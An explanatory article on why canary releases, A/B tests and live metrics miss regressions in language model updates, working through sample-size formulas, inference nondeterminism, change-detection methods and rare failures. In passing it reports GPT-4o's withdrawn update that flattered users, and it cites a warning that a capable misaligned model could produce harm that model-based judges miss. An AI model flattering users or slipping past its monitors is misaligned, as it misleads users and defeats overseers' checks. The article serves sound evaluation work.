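# Why canary windows and live metrics miss regressions in language model updates

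## How a staged rollout tests a model update

In a staged rollout, a company releases a new version of its software to growing shares of users and decides at each step whether to continue or stop. Companies that operate large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use staged rollouts to update their models. A small group of users gets the new version first. Engineers compare that group with the users still on the old version for hours or days, and if the metrics look normal, they extend the new version to everyone. The aim is to catch any regression, meaning any way in which the new version behaves worse than the old one, while it still affects few people.

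Engineers developed staged rollouts for ordinary software, where they work well because the typical regression is a crash, an error or a slow page. A language model can also get worse while still answering every request promptly, for instance by reasoning less carefully or flattering its users more. Whether a staged rollout catches such a change depends on what the company measures, on how many people and for how long.

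Language model updates are frequent and reach many people. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*, reported that GPT-5.5 came out six weeks after GPT-5.4, when ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users. One percent of those users is more than nine million people.

### What an update can change

The most far-reaching updates replace a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this for ChatGPT. Engineers take a base model and train it on sample answers written by people or existing models. They then have it write its own answers, rate them on several "reward signals" (whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether users like it) and adjust the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. Teams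 usually test many small changes to this process separately, then combine them into one new model. GPT-4o, which ChatGPT began using in May 2024, went through five major updates in its first year.

A company can also change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. One way is to edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. OpenAI's *Model release notes* record a system prompt update of 22 January 2026 that gave GPT-5.2 Instant a more conversational personality. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers three changes made in the spring of 2026 to Claude Code, its programming assistant. In March the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. Later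 that month it changed Claude Code to delete the model's old reasoning once after a session had been idle for an hour, but a bug deleted it again on every later turn. In April it added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of replies and made the code worse. Anthropic reversed or fixed all three changes.

Each of these counts as a new version in a staged rollout. The rollout compares the system's outputs, which can be done without knowing which part changed.

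### From assignment to verdict

Testing starts before any user sees the new version. In an offline evaluation, engineers run the model on a fixed set of prompts and score the answers. OpenAI does this for mathematics, coding and chat, adds safety tests, and has experienced staff try the model by hand. It then runs an A/B test, which compares two versions on a small number of randomly assigned users. The live metrics, which the company measures during real use, include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and usage patterns.

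Engineers call the small first group the canary, after the birds that miners once took underground as an early warning of gas. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's guidance on running online services, defines canarying as a partial and time-limited deployment of a change and its evaluation. The control is everything still on the old version. The canary window is the period in which engineers watch the canary before expanding the rollout.

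The first step is to assign traffic, which should be done at random so that the version is the only systematic difference between the two groups. Google describes a client that sends two requests in a row. The canary handles the first, its answer changes what the client sends next, and the second request goes to the control. In a chatbot, this would happen constantly if the company split traffic by message, because every message depends on the previous reply. That is a good reason to assign whole users instead.

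Engineers then compare the canary with a control. In *Canary analysis*, Davidovich and Chamley draw on practice at Google and the navigation app Waze. They advise against using long-running production servers as the control, because those servers have warm caches and other advantages that a fresh deployment lacks. They recommend starting a new copy of the old version at the same time as the canary, with the same number of machines and the same kind of traffic. Engineers can also check the comparison setup with an A-A test, in which the "canary" is identical to the current version and should pass every time.

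Google's guidance gives the example of a faulty release that fails 20% of the requests it receives. Releasing it to everyone at once would make 20% of all requests fail. If it goes only to a canary with 5% of traffic, 1% of all requests fail (20% of 5%). This limits the damage but makes the fault harder to see, because the service's overall error rate rises by only one percentage point, which may look like normal fluctuation. When engineers split the error rate by version, they see about 20% on the canary and very little on the control.

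The last step is to decide whether the rollout should continue. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes the system that automates this decision at Google, where it evaluated hundreds of thousands of changes a day. A rollout tool deploys the change to part of a service, then sends the analysis service a list of the canary and control machines and the time period to analyze. The analysis service runs a set of checks, each of which applies a statistical function to the canary's and control's figures for one metric, such as the crash rate, and returns a pass or a fail. If any check fails, the whole evaluation fails, and the rollout tool can stop, roll back or alert a person. The evaluation tests only whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the control, so a canary can pass even if both perform badly.

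The service needs at least five minutes of data. Davidovich and Chamley recommend at least 50 measurements per metric, so an analysis can take several hours. Google's guidance bases the maximum length of a canary on how often the team releases, because a team that releases daily and runs one canary at a time cannot watch each one for a week. It also suggests several stages, starting with a very small one that relies on unmistakable signals such as crashes and failed requests. Later stages are larger and can use metrics that need more data.

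### The canary as a hypothesis test

The canary and the control will differ a little by chance, so engineers need a rule for when a difference is large enough to act on. They usually use a hypothesis test. They start from a null hypothesis, normally that the two versions do not differ on the metric, and reject it if the observed difference would be improbable under that assumption.

Such a test can make two kinds of error. A false alarm, or type I error, is finding a difference between versions that do not differ. The significance level is the probability of a false alarm when there is no difference, and is conventionally 5%. A miss, or type II error, is failing to detect a real difference. Statistical power is the probability of detecting a difference of a given size, and is conventionally set at 80%. A test designed to that standard therefore misses one in five regressions of exactly the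 size it was designed to find.

The two percentages reflect a judgement about how serious each kind of error is. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) traces them to the statistician Jacob Cohen, who treated a false alarm as about four times as serious as a miss and suggested that ratio as a default for behavioural research. A company releasing a model to hundreds of millions of people might well want the opposite ratio, since a false alarm delays the release and a miss exposes everyone to the regression.

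When the metric is a rate, such as the share of conversations that end in a complaint, the number of observations each group needs follows from a standard formula that Naqvi and colleagues give. For two-sided significance of 5% and power of 80% it is

n = 7.85 × [p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)] / (p1 − p0)²

Here p0 is the rate under the old version, p1 is the rate under the new one, and n is the number in each group. The factor 7.85 is (1.960 + 0.842)², where the two numbers are the normal-curve values for the chosen significance and power. The bracket measures how much yes-or-no outcomes vary by chance. The denominator is the square of the difference the team wants to detect, so halving that difference roughly quadruples the required sample.

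Suppose 10% of conversations draw a complaint under the old version and 11% under the new one. The bracket is 0.09 + 0.0979 = 0.1879, the denominator is 0.0001, and n is about 14,750 conversations per group. A service with millions of users in its canary can easily reach that number. Detecting a rise from 10% to 10.5% would take about 57,800 per group. Detecting Google's faulty release against a control that fails one request in a thousand would take only a few dozen requests per group, though the formula is rough at numbers that small.

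Stricter settings require moderately more observations. *The experimental design of postmortem studies*, a medical methods paper, lists a multiplier of 10.51 for 90% power and 12.99 for 95%, in place of 7.85. Detecting the rise from 10% to 11% would require about 19,700 and 24,400 observations per group, respectively.

The formula assumes that observations are independent, but conversations with the same person are not. Naqvi and colleagues describe the standard correction for clustered observations, which is to multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the cluster size and the ICC, or intracluster correlation, measures how alike a cluster's members are. With 20 conversations per user and an ICC of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so the required sample rises from 14,750 conversations per group to about 28,800. A team that omits this correction will overestimate its canary's sensitivity.

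Checking results repeatedly as they arrive during a rollout also makes false alarms more likely. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) simulated this at Netflix in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*. They ran 100 comparisons of two identical versions and applied two common tests at the 5% level after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per group. One test gave 57 false alarms and the other gave 64. The paper proposes a sequential test, which requires stronger evidence at each check so that the total risk of a false alarm stays under 5% however often anyone looks. In the same simulations, it gave no false alarms.

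Lindon and colleagues also argue that comparing averages is too narrow. Two versions can have the same average delay while one makes a minority of users wait far longer. Their test therefore compares the whole distribution of a metric.

### What "no significant difference" leaves open

A canary that shows no significant difference does not establish that the new version is no worse. Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that the calculation assumes there is no difference, so a result that fits the assumption cannot be evidence for it. A small sample will fit almost any assumption. With only 2,000 conversations in each group, the test has about 18% power to detect the same rise in complaints from 10% to 11%, so more than four times out of five the team will see "no significant difference" for a version that is worse.

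In a non-inferiority test, the team first states the largest loss it would tolerate, called the margin. The null hypothesis is that the new version is worse by at least that much, and the version passes only if the data rule this out. Suppose the margin is one percentage point and both groups show complaint rates of exactly 10%. With 2,000 conversations per group, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the increase in complaints is about 1.6 points, so the version does not pass. With 14,750 per group, the bound falls to about 0.6 points and the version passes. An ordinary test, whose null hypothesis is that the versions are equal, would have reported "no significant difference" in both cases.

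Halsey illustrates the same point with invented data on the heart rates of deer, where differences under 10 beats a minute do not matter. In an ordinary test, neither of two samples shows a statistically significant difference. Only one of them rules out a difference of 10 beats or more, which supports the conclusion that any difference is too small to matter. The other sample leaves the question open, so more data are needed. Lindon and colleagues build a similar rule into their canary test, which ends without an alarm only when the data show that any difference is within a tolerance the developer has set.

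A canary with too little data tends to pass the ordinary test but fail a non-inferiority test. Someone still has to choose the margin for the non-inferiority test, and there is no obvious figure for a metric such as complaints per conversation.

### The cost of watching many metrics

A single metric covers little of what can go wrong, so teams add more, and each one adds another chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent metrics, each tested at the 5% significance level, the probability that at least one flags a version no different from the old one is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Google's analysis service fails the whole evaluation if one check fails, and with these 20 metrics, a rule like that would stop most harmless releases.

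Teams respond by loosening the alarm thresholds. The standard method is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% among the 20 metrics and tests each at 0.25%. This restores the overall false-alarm rate, but each group then needs about 28,000 observations to keep 80% power to detect a rise from 10% to 11%. If the canary stays the same size, it misses more regressions. Google's guidance describes the same trade-off informally. Strict definitions of acceptable behaviour stop good releases, and loose ones let bad releases through. The guidance recommends perhaps a dozen metrics at most, and warns that operators may disable or ignore a canary process that is too noisy.

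Davidovič and Beyer report that users have overridden a failed canary and pushed a broken release. Their service also becomes somewhat less strict on its own, because it learns from past rollouts which checks commonly fail for a given program and disregards those failures. If a team keeps retrying a release with a dangerous anomaly, the service eventually treats the anomaly as normal.

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes a more systematic rule, used by the music service Spotify. A change ships only if at least one success metric improves significantly, every guardrail metric passes a non-inferiority test, no metric is significantly worse, and every check on the experiment itself passes, such as whether users split between the groups in the planned proportions. Guardrail metrics are those the company does not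 want to damage but is not trying to improve. Because all of them must pass, adding another gives a harmful change no extra chance of shipping, so the guardrail tests need no Bonferroni correction to their significance level.

Requiring a release to pass every guardrail can reject most harmless changes. If each of ten independent guardrails has 80% power, a change that harms none of them passes all ten with probability 0.8 to the tenth power, which is under 11%. For a rule with ten guardrails and a success criterion, Schultzberg and colleagues would restore 80% power for the whole decision by dividing the 20% risk of a miss by eleven and designing each test for about 98% power. That takes much larger samples. Without samples that large, a team will see most of its good releases fail and will be under pressure to widen the margins.

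### What a canary needs in order to work

For a canary to stop a regression, four things have to be true:

1. The defect occurs often enough among the canary's users, within the window, to stand out from chance.
2. A metric registers it with the right sign, so that worse behaviour moves the number in the direction the team reads as worse.
3. Engineers can attribute the movement to the update, and not to another change or to a shift in how people use the product.
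4. The defect shows before the window closes.

A large sample can reveal a small change in a metric, but even nine million users do not help if the metric rises when the model's behaviour gets worse. In April 2025, OpenAI's small A/B test favoured an update to GPT-4o that the company withdrew within days because it flattered people. The test also needs a control group using the old model at the same time, because a comparison of the service before and after the update would also pick up unrelated differences, such as those between a weekend and a working day.

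Acute software faults usually meet all four conditions, and staged rollouts have a good record of catching them. Lindon and colleagues describe a release of the Netflix application with a bug that stopped videos from playing on several kinds of device. Their sequential test detected the drop in successful starts after 11 seconds. In another release, videos took slightly longer to start, and the test detected the delay in about 65 seconds. The company's earlier method would have needed half an hour or more. According to Davidovich and Chamley, Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that users would notice. Davidovič and Beyer write that Google's analysis service has probably prevented hundreds of outages serious enough to call for a formal review, and that groups that do not use it have noticeably more such reviews.

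These are the companies' own estimates, and the Google comparison may partly reflect which teams chose to adopt the service. Davidovič and Beyer say its effect was very hard to measure. They considered deliberately letting some failed releases through, but expected no clear signal because many other factors affect how bad an outage gets. Even if the true figures are much lower, there is a strong case for using canaries to catch this class of fault. That case also applies to language models, whose servers can crash, time out or return errors like any others.

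## What random output does to the comparison

An engineer can usually reproduce a crash by repeating the request that caused it, but a language model's bad answer may not recur, because the same prompt can produce different outputs on different runs. This property, called nondeterminism, is often blamed for the difficulty of testing language models. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) says that developers must account for considerable nondeterminism and be prepared for large samples, which is true of some comparisons but not of the simplest kind of canary.

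### Why the same prompt gets different answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software turns the scores into probabilities. If z_i is the score of token i and T is a setting called the temperature, the probability of that token is

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

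The software then draws a token at random from this distribution. Companies do this to make the writing more varied. A lower temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens. At temperature zero the software takes the top token, so the same prompt should always give the same reply.

In practice it often does not. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces the remaining variation mainly to how busy the server is. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum affects the result. For instance, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch. Its kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the graphics processor, add numbers in an order that depends partly on the size of the batch.

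*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. When the batch holds one request, the kernel splits the sum between two processing units and computes (a + b) + (c + d). When the batch holds four requests, one unit adds the same numbers from left to right. The two results may differ in their last digits. The difference rarely matters, but if two tokens have almost equal scores, it can change which one scores higher, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on that token.

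Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open-weight model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The first 102 tokens were the same in all 1,000 responses. The responses first differed at Feynman's place of birth, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The lab then switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 completions were identical.

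### The price of repeatable serving

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they cannot always use the fastest method for each batch size. In the lab's test on a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request requiring determinism could force a whole batch onto the slow kernels and cut its throughput by 56%. The paper suggested that this was why operators mostly kept deterministic serving for debugging and verification. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74%. They recovered much of the speed by processing each new prompt alone and padding the later steps to a fixed batch size.

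Making output deterministic now slows serving much less than it once did. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) keeps most of the fast kernels and fixes only the few values through which the batch affects which kernel is chosen. Its system takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving programs.

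Those built-in modes are also not fully deterministic. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the raw token scores for identical text under different batch sizes, ways of splitting the prompt, and server cache states. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four deterministic configurations tested gave matching scores every time. With Gemma 3 4B, all four produced mismatches in every type of test. The paper's own formally verified engine gave matching scores in all 5,488 comparisons, but it runs more slowly than the standard modes.

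Even a perfectly deterministic engine guarantees repeatable output only for one model in one setup. An update to the weights changes the token scores, so the model may pick a different token when two are nearly tied, just as it may when the batch changes. A company with fully deterministic servers would still find that its new version worded many answers differently, and would still have to work out whether they were worse.

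### Why a yes-or-no metric loses nothing

Suppose a canary records whether each conversation ends in failure, and takes one conversation from each of many unrelated users. The count of failures varies partly because of which prompts people happen to send and partly because of what the model happens to write. Let q be the probability that a given prompt leads to a failure, and p the average of q over all prompts. The variance of a single outcome is then

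average of q(1 − q) + variance of q = p(1 − p)

Random output contributes the first term and the mix of prompts contributes the second. The average of q² appears in both terms with opposite signs, so it cancels, and the sum is p(1 − p) regardless of how much of the randomness comes from each source.

One hypothetical model has a 50% chance of failing on any prompt. Another always fails on half of the prompts and never on the rest. Both have a failure rate p of 50% and a variance p(1 − p) of 0.25. In the first, all of the variance comes from randomness in the output, and in the second, all of it comes from differences between prompts. A canary that runs each prompt once can't distinguish the two models, and it needs the same number of conversations to detect a given rise in failures in either. The usual sample-size formula therefore contains the failure rates but no term for temperature. *AgentAssay*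 (Bhardwaj, 2026), which presents a method for testing AI agents that behave differently from run to run, uses the same variance formula.

Temperature can still affect the failure rate. If a higher setting makes the model fail more often, the canary is as likely to detect that regression as any other.

### Graded scores and paired comparisons

Unlike a success rate, an average score on a scale does not determine the variance. A 70% success rate always gives a variance of 0.21, but answers that average 70 points out of 100 might all score 70 or might vary widely. Suppose the average score varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 10 points, and repeated answers to the same prompt vary by the same amount. The variance of one score is then 100 + 100 = 200, so an unpaired canary needs twice as many conversations as it would if every answer scored exactly its prompt's average.

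Random output can do far more damage to a paired comparison, in which both versions answer the same prompts and engineers look at the difference on each one. Offline evaluations usually allow this. A live canary usually does not, because each user gets a reply from only one version. The attraction of pairing is that it cancels differences in difficulty between prompts, since a hard prompt tends to be hard for both versions. It cannot cancel the randomness in the answers. If each version answers each of n prompts k times, the variance of the average difference in failure rate is

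(1/n) × [variance of (q1 − q0) + (W0 + W1)/k]

where q0 and q1 are a prompt's failure probabilities under the old and new versions, and W0 and W1 are the averages of q(1 − q) for each. Resampling shrinks only the second term. The first reflects how unevenly the update affects different prompts, and only more prompts will reduce its contribution.

If we compare the fixed model with an exact copy of itself, the two agree on every prompt, so the difference between their average scores has zero variance. For the coin-flip model and its copy, with one answer per prompt, the variance is 0.5/n. It would be the same if the copies had answered different prompts, so pairing doesn't reduce it. Averaging ten answers per prompt lowers it to 0.05/n.

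To turn this into a sample size, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, use a standard formula for paired yes-or-no results with one answer from each version:

n = (z_α √ψ + z_β √(ψ − δ²))² / δ²

Here δ is the true difference between the versions, and ψ, the discordance, is the share of prompts on which exactly one of them fails. The two z values again depend on the chosen false-alarm rate and power. Suppose an update raises the failure rate from 50% to 51%, and the team wants a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power. If the fixed model starts failing on 1% of prompts and improves on none, the discordance is 1% and the test needs about 620 prompts. Two versions of the coin-flip model differ on half of all prompts by chance alone, so the test needs about 30,900 prompts, as many as each group in an unpaired canary needs.

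Sadeghian and colleagues tabulate the formula for less extreme cases, at 80% power and a lenient false-alarm rate of about 16%:

| True difference in accuracy | 5% discordance | 10% discordance | 20% discordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 67 | 135 | 270 |
| 3 points | 187 | 376 | 753 |
| 1 point | 1,695 | 3,391 | 6,782 |

The numbers nearly double at the conventional 5% level. They are counts of cases for which someone has established the right answer, which takes a lot of work for open-ended conversation.

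The final stage of Sadeghian and colleagues' canary uses 600 labelled cases, enough to detect differences of between 1.7 and 3.4 points. They tested it in simulation on 13 streams of tabular data, such as electricity prices and flight delays, with models retrained as the data changed. At one of the lower retraining costs they tried, removing the canary and the rollbacks it triggers gave a better overall result on 11 of the 13 streams. On the electricity data, a more precise way of assigning cases to the canary did not lead to better decisions, which they attributed to short windows that did not represent later data. A canary may do less harm in a chatbot, where keeping the old model for another week is seldom as harmful as keeping an outdated forecaster. The problem of unrepresentative windows carries over to chatbots more easily, because measuring Tuesday's conversations more carefully does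 not make them representative of the weekend's.

### How large the noise is in practice

Xin and colleagues measured how much variation batching alone causes. They ran two models on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, at temperature zero and under three levels of server load. With standard software, the load changed the text of the answer on 790 problems for Qwen3-30B and 484 for Llama 3.1 70B, but changed the final answer on only 33 and 16. Most of the differences were in wording, and many of the changes to final answers cancelled out, so each model's accuracy moved by 0.3 points.

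A team that saw a new version score 0.3 points lower on this test could not rule out that the server had been busier. If two versions differed in correctness on 2.5% of problems (33 of GSM8K's 1,319), detecting a one-point drop at the 5% level would require about 1,540 problems by the formula, more than GSM8K has. Some systems are much noisier. Zhao and colleagues cite work on hosted models in which supposedly deterministic runs of the same task produced gaps of up to 70% between the best and worst scores. A team can find the figure for its own system with an A-A test on the evaluation itself, running the old version twice over the same prompts under realistic load.

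Error bars show this uncertainty, and their width depends heavily on whether the calculation pairs the two systems' results on each problem. Xin and colleagues compared their system with SGLang's deterministic mode on the same problems. In one comparison the scores were 93.48% and 93.63%, each with a 95% interval of about 1.3 points either way. Treating the scores as coming from separate samples would give the difference an interval of about 1.9 points either way. The paired interval ran from −0.92 to +0.66 points, less than half as wide. Both engines gave repeatable answers, so random variation from batching did not add to the disagreement between them.

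### Reproducing a user's report

Random output also makes complaints harder to investigate. Qin and colleagues point out that an operator may be unable to reproduce one request without the load and cache history under which it first ran. In the Feynman experiment, eight of 1,000 completions contained "New York City", so an engineer would have to run the prompt about 370 times for a 95% chance of seeing that wording again. If a user reported a dangerous reply that was equally rare, ten clean reruns would be almost no evidence that the report was mistaken.

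Deterministic serving largely solves this problem, even when the model samples its tokens at random. Xin and colleagues fixed the random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random draws, and generated 512 answers at temperature 1. When they reran them in different batches, all 512 matched the originals. A company that logs the seed and the prompt could therefore check a complaint with one rerun, as long as it still has the same weights and server setup.

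### Many conversations from one user

We have assumed so far that each conversation comes from a different user. In a real canary, users return, so the required sample size has to be multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ to correct for clustered observations, where m is the number of conversations per user and ρ is the intracluster correlation.

With 20 conversations per user and ρ = 0.2, the factor is 4.8, so a canary of 5,000 users and 100,000 conversations has the power of about 20,800 independent conversations. Following the same users until they have had 200 conversations each gives a million conversations, but the factor rises to 40.8 and the effective sample only to about 24,500. However long the canary runs, the effective sample cannot exceed 1/ρ, or five independent conversations, per user. For detecting a change in an average rate, enrolling more users is far more effective than running the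 canary longer.

At the same overall failure rate, random failures spread evenly across users are easier to detect than failures that hit the same users every time, contrary to the common claim. This is because the correlation ρ is high when some users are much more likely to meet a failure than others, and zero when everyone's conversations are equally likely to fail.

By the same formula, running an old prompt again gives as much information about the overall failure rate as running a new one if the model is the coin-flip model, where ρ is zero, and no new information if it is the fixed model, where ρ is one. Real models fall between the two, so a team with a limited budget should usually add prompts before adding runs of each, unless prompts are scarce or expensive to write.

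### Allowing a test to be inconclusive

An ordinary software test passes or fails on one run. Bhardwaj's method runs an agent repeatedly on one task and computes a 95% confidence interval for its pass rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is above the required rate, fails if the whole interval is below it, and otherwise gets a third verdict, inconclusive. Suppose the requirement is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of its runs. The interval starts at about 79% after 50 runs and about 83% after 100, so both results are inconclusive. After 200 runs it starts just above 85%, and the agent passes.

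In a comparison of two versions, the new one passes only if the test shows no significant drop and had enough power to detect a drop of the size that matters. This rule prevents a pass based on a tiny sample, which an ordinary canary check allows, but it is still weaker than a non-inferiority test. At 80% power, it would pass a regression of exactly the size that matters about one time in five, whereas a non-inferiority test at the 5% level would pass it about one time in twenty.

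Bhardwaj estimates that running each of 50 tasks 100 times would cost between $25,000 and $75,000 for complex agents on leading models. Sequential testing lowers the cost by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. To distinguish a 90% pass rate from 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of a miss, a test with a fixed number of runs needs about 100. A sequential test needs about 54 on average, by the standard approximation that Bhardwaj gives.

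Recording more about each run than whether it succeeded can also reduce the number of runs needed. Bhardwaj condenses the agent's tool use, reasoning steps and output structure into a "behavioural fingerprint", and reports 86% power to detect changes in experiments where pass-or-fail results had none. But an agent can use its tools in a different order and do the job equally well, so a changed fingerprint is a reason to look more closely and does not by itself show that the agent has got worse.

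### Detecting change and detecting harm

Outsiders can now detect changes in a model very cheaply. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends a model the single letter "x" and requests one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. Batching makes these numbers vary between requests, so the method averages several replies from each of two periods. It then shuffles the replies between the periods many times to see how often chance alone would produce a difference that large.

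The method can detect a single step of fine-tuning, meaning one small adjustment of the model's weights using one training example. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. On a benchmark of 290 slightly altered models, the method scored 0.915, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Repeatedly asking 100 algebra questions scored 0.878 and would cost $332 a year. Over more than four months, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints, each a model offered by a particular provider, and found 37 suspected changes.

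Many providers do not disclose these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents B3IT, a method that needs only the text of the reply. It searches for prompts on which two first tokens are almost tied, so that the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other at temperature zero. Even a tiny change in the weights tends to break the tie, and the same token then appears every time. The method costs about $2.20 a year per model, with similar accuracy. In 23 days it found changes at eight of 53 endpoints. The provider's public log confirmed that, in one of these cases, requests for one Mistral model had begun going to a different one.

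These methods are designed for customers who do not know whether the model has changed. A company running a canary already knows, because it made the change. If it applied either test to the canary and the control, it should expect an alarm for nearly every update to the weights, including the good ones. The log-probability method cannot distinguish a new model from a change of server hardware, and replies to the letter "x" cannot show quality because none of them is right or wrong. In a rollout, the log-probability method is useful for checking the comparison itself, for instance by confirming that the control's model stayed the same throughout the canary window. To find out whether the new version is worse, the company still needs a measure of quality and enough conversations to detect a change in it.

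## Why small samples miss rare and concentrated failures

Even with a good measure of quality, a canary has to contain enough failures to compare. If a model fails once in 10,000 conversations, or only for a small group of users, a canary that seems large may include very few of those failures.

### What zero failures can show

Suppose nobody sees a failure in n canary conversations. If the true failure rate is p and the conversations are independent, the probability of that result is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that still fits the result at the 95% confidence level is the one that makes this probability 5%:

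(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This approximation is called the rule of three, and it is good for n above 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons whose operations had not yet had a complication.

By this rule, 3,000 conversations without a failure rule out failure rates above 1 in 1,000, but not lower rates. The bound is also a poor way to compare two versions. Suppose the canary has no failures in 10,000 conversations and the control has two. If the team compares the canary's upper bound of 3 in 10,000 with the control's observed rate of 2 in 10,000, the canary looks worse even though it had fewer failures. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against mixing methods in this way.

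Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) encountered this problem in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, to write code that compares secret tokens without leaking information through its running time. Two thousand runs of each version typically contained no failures. That put both failure rates below about 1 in 670 but didn't show whether the training had helped. It took a few hundred thousand runs to show that it had helped.

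### Detecting a doubling

To find how many conversations a comparison needs, put p for the old failure rate and 2p for the new one into the sample-size formula for 80% power. When p is small, 1 − p and 1 − 2p are both close to 1, so

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + 2p(1 − 2p)] / p² ≈ 7.85 × 3p / p² ≈ 23.5/p

Whatever the failure rate p, a group of this size should contain about 23.5 failures under the old version and 47 under the new one. Collecting that many takes longer when failures are rarer.

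The table applies both rules. Its last column assumes a hypothetical service with 900 million conversations a week, one for each of ChatGPT's weekly users.

| Old failure rate | Conversations for a 95% chance of seeing one failure | Conversations per group to detect a doubling | Extra failures a week if the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 23,500 | 900,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 235,000 | 90,000 |
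| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 2.35 million | 9,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 23.5 million | 900 |

*Beyond Normality* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper whose co-authors include engineers at the social media company ByteDance, models early test groups of 1% and 10% of users. At the hypothetical service, a 1% canary would receive 9 million conversations in a week and about 1.3 million in a day. With a control of the same size, a week is enough to detect a doubling of failure rates as low as about 1 in 380,000, and a day is enough for rates as low as about 1 in 55,000. At a service with a million conversations a week, the same canary would receive 10,000, so it could detect a doubling only if the old rate were at least about 1 in 425. A much larger control reduces the number of conversations the canary needs by at most a third, because it removes only the old version's p from the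 3p in the formula.

A very large company can therefore detect quite rare regressions within days if it recognises every failure. Even then, a week-long canary would have only about a 40% chance of detecting an increase in the failure rate from 1 to 2 in a million, although that increase would cause 900 more failures every week after the full release. A kind of failure that the old version never produced is easier to catch, because one clear example may be enough to stop the rollout, and the canary needs only 3/p conversations to have a 95% chance of containing one.

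### When users do the counting

Companies often rely on users to report bad answers, and users miss most failures and complain about some good answers. Suppose, hypothetically, that they flag 10% of failures and 1% of good answers. If the failure rate is p, the share of conversations with a flag is

0.10 × p + 0.01 × (1 − p) = 0.01 + 0.09p

When the failure rate doubles from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, the flag rate rises from 1.0009% to 1.0018%. The formula then gives

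n = 7.85 × [0.010009 × 0.989991 + 0.010018 × 0.989982] / 0.000009² ≈ 1.9 billion

conversations per group, about 8,000 times the 235,000 that perfect detection would need. In a million conversations under the old version, users flag 10 of the 100 failures and about 10,000 good answers. The doubling adds nine flags to a total that varies by about 100 from sample to sample.

False flags increase the number of conversations needed more than missed failures do. If users flagged 10% of failures and no good answers, the test would need 2.35 million conversations per group. If they flagged every failure and 1% of good answers, it would need about 16 million. Once false flags outnumber real ones, the required number grows with 1/p² instead of 1/p, where p is the failure rate. If users flagged 10% of failures and 1% of good answers, detecting a doubling from 1 in a million would take about 19 trillion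 conversations per group.

A second check on the flagged conversations removes most of this penalty. If reviewers read every flagged conversation and made no mistakes, the requirement would fall to 2.35 million conversations per group, of which they would read about 23,500. If they wrongly confirmed just 1% of the false flags, the requirement would rise again to about 18 million. Companies can use another language model as the reviewer, but *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) cautions that such judges make mistakes and that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful behaviour they fail to detect.

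### Failures concentrated in one segment

A failure can also be common among a few users and invisible in the total. Imagine an update that cuts the success rate from 90% to 80% in 2% of sessions, say those in one language, and changes nothing elsewhere. Overall success falls from 90% to 89.8%. Detecting that drop takes

n = 7.85 × [0.9 × 0.1 + 0.898 × 0.102] / 0.002² ≈ 356,000

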